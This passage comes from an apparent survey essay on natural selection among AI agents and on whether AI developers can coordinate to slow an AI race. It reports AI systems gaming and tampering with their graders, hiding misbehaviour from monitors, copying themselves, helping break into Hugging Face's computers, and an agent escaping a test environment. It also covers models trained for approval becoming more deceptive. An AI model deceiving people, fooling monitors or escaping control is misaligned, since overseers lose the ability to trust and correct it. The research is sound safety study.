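Tomasik finds Christiano's argument plausible up to a point. Some altruists plan far ahead and will fight for power as hard as anyone, so competition may not eliminate them. But he expects them to remain a minority, because companies and governments plan well too. He also doubts that patience gives altruists much of an advantage. Caring about what happens in a million years doesn't help anyone push a rich company out of politics today. If advanced AI decides who has power, selfish investors can buy shares in AI companies as easily as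 altruists can. A selfish person who expects to live for a billion years also has good reason to be patient.

His own guess is that the mix of selfishness and altruism among powerful agents will stay roughly as it is among today's elites. He generally distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change, since clever people can often construct equally convincing arguments for opposite conclusions. This is a reasonable starting point for the next few decades, but a weaker guide to a population of AI agents that replaces itself every week, where even a small competitive disadvantage can add up over many generations.

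### What it would take to stop the competition

If power-maximisers can't be persuaded to coordinate, the alternative is to prevent them from appearing or growing strong. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating such agents, and limits on space settlement, reproduction, new technology and weapons production. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him.

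He warns that people who call for more control tend to imagine the best version of it but get a different one. The result might be a totalitarian state, or a dull and incompetent one that keeps newcomers out as the old guilds did, and learning and experiment might end. Control might also not work, since the authorities would also have to suppress rivalry within their own ranks without freezing everyone's values. Tomasik adds that a world without competition could still contain much suffering, for example if its rulers ran detailed simulations of evolution.

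A world of power-maximisers might also be less bleak than it sounds. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, such a world would contain plenty of consciousness. Carlsmith is more doubtful that it would contain pleasure and love, and suggests that people might feel about it much as they now feel about wild nature. He still thinks unrestrained competition is likely enough to be terrible that the best futures would need some limits on it.

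How strict the limits have to be depends partly on how easily settlers could defend themselves. One reader of the talk put the chance that defence would be easy at about 80%, because anyone attacking another star would have to send everything across enormous distances. By that estimate, leaving power-maximisers alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of confident predictions about wars in space.

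The limits wouldn't have to remove every competitor. In the basic model, a tax that slowed the other agents' growth by 0.01 per generation would cancel the growth disadvantage of loving music. If 0.2% of the other agents also took up music each generation, a tax of 0.006 would be enough to raise the music lovers' share from 20% to 50%. But someone would have to collect the tax everywhere, for as long as the competition would otherwise have lasted, and the taxed agents would have good reason to spend their wealth on getting rid of it.

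Trying to suppress all competition is worth the risk only if the partial survival of good values is bad enough. Shulman thinks an even split of the reachable universe could be half as good as the happy civilisation getting all of it. By the same reasoning, a future in which 20% of resources serve good values is a fifth as good as one in which all of them do. On this view, the attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of success, assuming that failure leaves nothing of value. If failure could mean a lasting tyranny that is worse than nothing, the chance would have to be higher.

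## Evidence on selection among AI agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will act on AI systems and make the most influential ones selfish. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doesn't claim to know how future systems will work. But he thinks we can predict the character of AI agents from the pressures on the people who build and use them, just as biologists worked out natural selection long before they knew about DNA. Selection can take a long time to remove a trait that is only slightly harmful. If a love of music slows its holders' growth by 1% per generation, it will disappear only if selection acts on them for hundreds of generations.

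*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and two colleagues, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI system that helps engineers build a smarter successor is selfish if people find the successor harder to understand, whatever the first system was trying to do.

Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some things that are profitable but illegal, so it tends to earn more and other companies copy it. In his scenario, people check the agents' work carefully at first, but stop after months without a mistake. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. A few developers building unselfish agents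 wouldn't help much, because less scrupulous rivals would outcompete them.

The story assumes that courts and customers rarely catch the second agent. If they caught it often enough, obeying the law would pay better.

### Breeding or blind selection

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, accepts that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for selection but denies that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet most are friendly, because breeders often kill dogs that attack people or at least stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between breeding and blind selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree, but argue that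 it matters a great deal for predicting whether AI systems will be selfish.

They compare present AI systems to domesticated animals because people control their reproduction. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. Companies also borrow one another's ideas and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection usually works through small changes passed from parent to offspring. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs.

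Companies can compete without making their products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that engineers understand large AI models much less well than aircraft. They answer that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked. Some potatoes turned out poisonous, but the farmers still controlled what they planted. Another objection is that an AI system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that a system with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument is circular. They say nobody has given a convincing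 reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

The comparison with dogs fits the few large models that companies train and test deliberately better than it fits the many agents that customers build from those models. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which owners keep the animals they like best and the breed changes over time without anyone having planned it. Customers who keep whichever agent is cheapest this month are doing something similar, so their agents can change over time in ways nobody planned, even though a person makes every choice.

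Much then depends on what customers can see. Passengers hear about plane crashes, but a company might never find out that its AI purchasing agent lies to suppliers, and it might not mind if it found out.

### The exchange over evolvable AI

In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their definition, quoted by The NESS (2026), covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that their paper argues against his work with Friederich.

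Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, finds the distinction useful and matches it to his own contrast between domesticated and feral animals. Developers already use repeated variation and selection to improve models and prompts. Boudry counts these methods as domesticated because people define the benchmarks and decide what to copy. In a shorter version of his criticism, published in the same journal, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but calls Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's estimate of how close it is "overstated".

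Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too. People increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophes. If an agent causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 tasks and its developer tests it on 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that the developer will see no catastrophe. If customers then give copies of the agent a million tasks a day, they can expect ten catastrophes a day.

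Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Copying provides heredity, but natural selection also requires Lewontin's other two conditions, variation and differences in fitness.

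Much of the reply rests on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle may justify regulating AI early, but it isn't evidence that selection is already strong.

### A market for arithmetic

The most direct experiment on selection is the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues described in October 2026. Reworded copies of successful agents' prompts, or standing instructions, replaced those of bankrupt agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds, and they ran the market ten times under each of three sets of rules, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

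Each round, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. In both markets, agents began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged 1 for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model reword that survivor's prompt for the replacement.

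The third version had no money. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of others, also picked at random. This neutral condition showed the effect of rewording without selection.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
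| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The payment rules made selection severe. At 37% accuracy, an agent in the first market could expect to earn 100 and pay 315 in fines each round, so an average agent would go bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent in the second market that wrote 309 tokens a round would also go bankrupt in the fifth round. To break even, agents needed 80% accuracy in the first market and no more than 100 tokens a round in the second.

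Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the rules did not penalize it, because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. By the end, prompts in the token market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory." In eight of the ten runs, all 20 surviving prompts descended from one original prompt. Breeding animals for one trait can also unexpectedly change another, as when people who wanted dogs with flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe.

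The neutral condition makes the token market result more convincing than the result from the first market. Without any selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because rewording tends to make prompts more elaborate. The rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running twelve tests, but ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect. Rewording may therefore explain part of the rise to 94% in the first market, though accuracy there ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition. In the token market, accuracy fell to 10% under selection, whereas it had risen to 67% with rewording alone.

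The researchers controlled both token use and accuracy, because they set the prices knowing that the two were linked. If a ministry instead charged for tokens to save electricity and didn't know about the link, it would control how much agents wrote, since it wanted shorter answers and got them. It would influence accuracy without controlling it, at least until it noticed the wrong answers and changed the charge. Nobody would have chosen the inaccurate agents, even though the ministry was deliberately selecting for agents that wrote less.

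The imaginary buyers in the token market also paid the same for every answer and never checked any. Real customers would soon drop an agent that got 90% of its sums wrong, but they might keep one that gave bad legal advice, because they would need a lawyer to check it. Pilgrim and colleagues note that in most real AI systems tokens cost money or are limited, so some pressure towards short answers probably exists already.

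Selection need not make agents worse. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game about giving to others and the more successful half survived each of ten generations. Cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, decreased among GPT-4o agents, and did not reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents. The experiment had no neutral condition, so changes in how agents passed on their strategies might explain some of the differences.

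### What successful users teach one another

The agents in the arithmetic market affected one another only through selection. In the simulation of 512 users, first published in February 2026, one user's assistant could also directly harm another's results. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies for three games, either from a "collective" attitude such as altruism or from a "selfish" one such as opportunism, and then turned them into code. Together, the models produced 9,216 strategies.

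In the public goods game, each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it to a pool. The pool doubles, and all the players share it equally. Each player ends up with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. In a group of four, a player who contributes gets back only half of their own unit and loses the other half. In a group of 64, they get back only about 0.03 and lose 0.97. In one of the other two games, players had to get half the group to help prevent a disaster. In the other, they had to share a resource, such as a forest, that shrinks if they take too much.

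After playing several games, each user compared results with one randomly chosen user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if their results were equal, and only about 52.5% if the other user had done better by a tenth of the possible range. Even so, by the formula for declining values, an attitude that always had this advantage would grow from 1% of users to 99% in about 184 generations, and the simulation ran for 2,000.

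The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total result and 100% at the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

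Small groups did better partly because some consisted entirely of collective users, who did well together and attracted imitators. If half of all users are collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely collective. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in a billion billion.

The result depends on users caring only about their own success and being able to see other people's. The simulation left out brand loyalty, the effort of switching and any dislike of selfish assistants. The assistants also could not communicate or build reputations, which often help people cooperate. The simulation shows where imitation would lead under these conditions, but not whether real users would get there or how quickly.

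### Training for approval

AI agents can also become more harmful under competition without one variant replacing another. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025; abstract in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*), El and Zou had models compete for simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. They trained the models to win more approval, then compared the gains with changes in harmful behaviour.

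| Setting | Gain from training | Rise in harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The harmful behaviour appeared even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The percentages compare each model with how it behaved before, so they don't show how common the behaviour was. A rise of 188.6% could be from 1 false post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to about 58.

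El and Zou changed models by training them and didn't study how some agents replace others, so their results don't directly show how fast deceptive agents would spread through a population. The results do lend some support to one of Hendrycks's assumptions, that a less honest agent can sell more. If customers then dropped the honest version, selection would add to the effect of training. A seller who knowingly used the dishonest version would have some control over the deception, but one who saw only the sales figures might not know about it.

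### Helping people as insurance

Selection might also favour AI systems that help people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, present a mathematical model of when this would happen. They divide AI systems into lineages, each of many copies that share model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and computing infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy can put all its resources into making more copies or divert some to helping people.

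An AI lineage's dependence on people isn't enough to make helping them worthwhile. Suppose one lineage makes people healthier and richer, and they build more data centres. Every other lineage can use those data centres too, even if it did nothing to help, so the helpful lineage has spent effort on a benefit that its competitors share.

Helping people can improve an AI lineage's chances of survival if people decide which systems to repair after a failure. A faulty update or a power cut may disable every copy in a lineage at once. If people mainly repair the copies that have helped them, having some helpful copies protects the lineage from being wiped out.

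Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a failure in each cycle, and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. People repair only helpful copies, and no lineage can repair itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal cycles, but its first failure destroys it, so it has a 13% chance of lasting 100 cycles. Long-run growth is fastest when a fifth of the copies help. The lineage's growth factor in each normal cycle is then 2% smaller than if none helped, but some copies survive a failure.

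People might also repair some unhelpful copies by mistake, and a lineage might be able to repair itself. The share of helpful copies that selection favours is then:

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a failure and *c* is the fraction of resources that helping uses up. People repair a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their repairs. *a* is the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of people's ability to repair it. If the result is below 0, selection favours no help.

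With the same 2% and 10%, this gives two thresholds. People have to target repairs with more than about 86% accuracy, even if a lineage can't repair itself. The lineage's ability to repair itself also has to stay below about 20% of people's ability to repair it, even if they target perfectly. If people are 95% accurate and the lineage has 5% of their ability, selection favours helping in only about 9% of copies.

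Either condition could fail over time. A lineage could use resources for its own backups instead of for people, and once backups gave it more protection for the same resources, selection would favour using them only for backups. The number of AI systems could also grow faster than people's ability to repair them. Each copy could then get less help from people, even if AI technology hadn't improved.

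Accurate targeting may also die out. Finding out which systems have been helpful takes time and money. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, people who leave the checking to others do better than those who do it. In the model, doing better means having more descendants, so the people who check eventually disappear, and then so do the helpful systems. Checking can survive if those who do it get enough extra benefit themselves and enough people are already checking.

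This part of the model is less realistic, because people don't inherit a fixed habit of checking AI systems. A government could tax everyone and hire inspectors. But even without inheritance, each customer would still prefer that somebody else paid for the tests.

AI may also give people some help, but not enough. In one set of 1,000 simulated histories, AI could keep growing without people, and the histories differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of these histories, enough help evolved within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. Early failures benefited people by slowing the growth of AI.

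### When the breeder makes mistakes

Lo and Zhao also consider direct control, in which people limit the copying of AI systems that they judge to be selfish. This resembles the breeding that Boudry and Friederich describe. In one example, helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%, only appearing to help reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Inspectors misjudge selfish and helpful systems 10% of the time, but they always mistake systems that fake helpfulness for helpful ones.

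If being judged selfish cuts a system's copying by 30%, helpful systems do best, keeping 87.3% of their possible growth, compared with 85% for fakers and 73% for openly selfish systems. If the cut is 90%, fakers still keep 85%, but helpful systems keep only 81.9% because inspectors sometimes punish them by mistake. Helpful systems do best only when the cut is between about 12% and 56%.

This example weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply about deception. A system that only looks helpful can spread without intending to deceive anyone, just as a harmless fly can survive because it looks like a wasp. But the example assumes that such systems already exist and that inspectors never catch one. If inspectors could learn to recognise them, a heavy penalty might work after all.

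People also have to maintain control over time. Suppose they stop rewarding or penalising AI systems, and the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls by 5% per cycle because helping is a disadvantage. After 50 cycles, or about one human generation at two cycles a year, the ratio would be about 8% of its starting value.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that very advanced AI systems would probably plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) find that such planning could make change much faster without steering it in the right direction. If AI agents judge possible improvements by the wrong standard, trying more of them only leads to the wrong result sooner. Selection on real outcomes could eventually correct the mistake, but perhaps slowly.

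### What is known about deployed agents

None of these experiments followed agents that real customers had chosen. The arithmetic market used one model and one kind of task. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because it is hard to estimate how often shared failures happen or how accurately people can target repairs.

There is better evidence that AI systems can have the traits Hendrycks fears than that selection produces them. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 test of about 1,200 agents at OpenAI. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 helped break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lo and Zhao also cite training experiments in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure,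 the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. These agents could supply variation for selection to act on, but nobody has shown that they spread by outcompeting more honest ones.

Deployed AI systems have also damaged shared resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* mentions programs that collected training data from small code-hosting websites so aggressively that some went down. Competition for data is enough to explain this, even if there was no selection among the programs.

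Boudry's evidence for domestication comes mainly from how companies treat their models. In *The Selfish Machine*, a version of the argument for general readers, Boudry (2025) points out that companies hurry to fix chatbots that encourage suicide or urge a journalist to leave his spouse. This is good evidence that developers select against faults the public can see. It is weaker evidence about the prompts and tools that users add to a model, which they can copy from one another without the developer's involvement. Pilgrim and colleagues turned a fairly poor calculator into a very good or a very bad one by changing only the prompts. Selection could therefore be strong among the agents that people build from models even if it is weak among the models themselves.

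Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model's capabilities. A website where people share agents could provide some of the data by recording which prompts users copied and testing samples each month. If the copied prompts were less accurate than the ignored ones, and accuracy fell from month to month, selection would be a likely cause. The data would also need to include how prompts change when people reword them without choosing the best, because rewording alone may have raised accuracy by 29 percentage points in the arithmetic market.

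## Whether the participants in an AI race can stop it

Thousands of customers who copy one another's AI agents have no practical way to agree on a rule, but the developers of the most capable models might, because there are only a handful of them and their leaders know one another. Of all the competitions in AI, this is the one whose participants are most likely to share control. During 2026 several of those leaders also said publicly that they wanted to slow down, so the race is now a test of how much participants can slow it when they want to.

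### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

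The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* measures enmity. When it is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, µ and *e* both equal 1, and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all five choose complete safety, each has a 20% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises that chance by about 0.01, and since winning is worth 1, it gains about 0.01. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the 20% of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.002. Each team therefore benefits from cutting safety. As they all cut, winning becomes worth less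 because the winner is less likely to avoid disaster. They stop at a safety level of 0.2, where the gain and the loss from cutting another 0.01 are both 0.002.

With *n* teams, the chance of disaster is:

1 − µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions and the chance is zero. In the example, it is 80% with five teams and would be 50% with two.

The teams gain nothing by taking these risks. Each still has a 20% chance of winning, as it would if all five took full precautions, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.2 to 0.04. Like the ten developers in the earlier game, they all want an outcome that none can bring about alone.

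The table uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to show how the chance of disaster changes with what the teams know, keeping µ at 1.

| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

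Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does. But if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is rarely weak. The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team cuts more corners if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close behind.

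Real developers know a good deal about their own models, so the last two rows of the table are the relevant ones. There, publishing every team's capability makes no difference at full enmity and reduces the risk at half enmity. But if µ is 2, two fully hostile teams face a 33% risk when each knows only its own capability and a 42% risk when each knows both. Openness can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the teams are and how much cutting corners helps.

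These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or *e* for real companies. The model also leaves out inspections, new entrants and any way for teams to make promises. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries, or agree to keep more precautions than each would choose alone.

### Why rivals fail to agree

If racing leaves every team worse off, they should be able to find a deal that suits them all. Assadi takes two obstacles to such deals from Fearon's work on war, and both apply to companies.

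One obstacle to stopping a race is private information, which here means things each side knows about its own strength but can't reveal without weakening itself. The United States would find it hard to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy plan one. AI developers have a similar problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an outside evaluation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

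Assadi suggests that cryptography might help. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer might one day prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing its methods. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes a much more drastic plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would regulate advanced AI together, and every AI researcher could see almost anything that any other could. This would make cheating harder, but if the deal collapsed, each side would have the other's best methods and the race would resume from there.

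The other obstacle is that participants can't be sure their rivals will keep an agreement. If two countries split disputed land according to their chances of winning a war, the larger share makes the stronger country even stronger, and nothing stops it from trying to take the rest later. A developer that pauses has the same worry, because a rival could use the pause to catch up and then refuse to pause in turn.

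Assadi considers the deposits that Hovi and collaborators proposed for environmental treaties, and also "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce a deal. But one side might sabotage the robots. In a 2015 programming contest about a fictional nuclear inspection, entrants wrote software that looked honest to expert judges but cheated. The winning program altered how much data it analysed, so that an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could get credit for dismantling weapons it never had.

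Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve the problem by showing one another their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because systems like today's might understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

### Fishing boats and refrigerators

People have sometimes overcome both obstacles. The fishers of Alanya, who took turns at the fishing spots, needed no outside power to enforce their rules. An AI race has some of the features that helped them. It has few participants, who deal with one another repeatedly and can recognise each other.

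But the fishers in Alanya could see when somebody had taken their spot, whereas a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. Licences kept newcomers out of the fishery, but no licence limits who may develop AI. The boats also rotated through all the spots over the year, so no fisher was permanently stuck with a bad one, while a freeze on AI capabilities would leave the leader in the lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed a slowdown, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

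The limits on CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, show that a much larger group can also succeed. Countries began signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and all of them eventually joined. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Emissions of one CFC began to rise again in the 2010s, but they fell after scientists detected the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China.

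An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. But it would have no equivalent of the air samples that revealed cheating on CFCs without anyone's permission. The bigger difference is that AI developers would have to limit the capability they sell. CFC manufacturers found other chemicals that kept refrigerators cold, so customers barely noticed the change. An AI developer that stayed outside an agreement might gain far more than a country that went on making CFCs.

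Better records might partly make up for the missing air samples. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log how it uses all its computing power and publish the share that goes to each use. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. The paper accepts that companies could cheat the basic version, but argues that stricter audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade them.

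It would be harder for an auditor to verify that a model is safe than to count computing hours. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An auditor also can't confirm a safety claim that the company has never stated clearly.

### What the developers did in 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to akrolsmir's copy of the signatures (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, signed it.

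Pachocki wrote on 6 September that developers hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer." Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce standards that companies had so far followed voluntarily.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan about a week later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much by studying their dangers. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and partly because OpenAI's agents had helped break into Hugging Face's computers.

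Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do straight away. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean leaving enough time for safety work, not halting progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably.

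The second step might be illegal, since American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Amodei called some kinds of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued all four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

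At the end of that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

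The most specific proposals came in November, when Pachocki published a record of the perplexity of OpenAI's models, which measures how well they predict text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Pachocki suggested that developers commit to shared limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

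Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. But they write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

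Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he publishes Anthropic's scores and says he is "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing". But he disputes the choice of perplexity as the measure, because it reflects only the first stage of training and misses the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code or solve science problems. Kaplan argues that companies could easily game a limit based on perplexity, and that it would push them to do more of the training it doesn't cover.

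Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise the same worry about gaming. They point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so could stay within the limit. They would still welcome a perplexity limit, preferably as part of a larger system.

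So the two companies disagree about how to measure capability, but neither objects to a limit. Negotiators can settle that kind of dispute. After agreeing on a measure, they would still have to agree on inspection and punishment, where Fearon's two obstacles arise.

### A power they have not used

On one reading, the leading AI developers already have the power to slow the race but have not used it. The people who run these companies say they want a slower race, and there are few enough of them to meet in one room.

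They have also shown that they can slow down without being ruined. OpenAI said that in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, described further steps by Anthropic. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Its share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news.

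One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors would accept a longer delay. The steps show that each company, like the factory owner who might move abroad, has some room to go slower alone, but they don't yet show that the companies can slow the whole industry.

Amodei describes a mechanism that might let participants stop the race. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. It could spread a practice that attracts staff and costs little, such as publishing risk reports, but it is less likely to spread a delay that costs billions in sales. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also discourages such practices.

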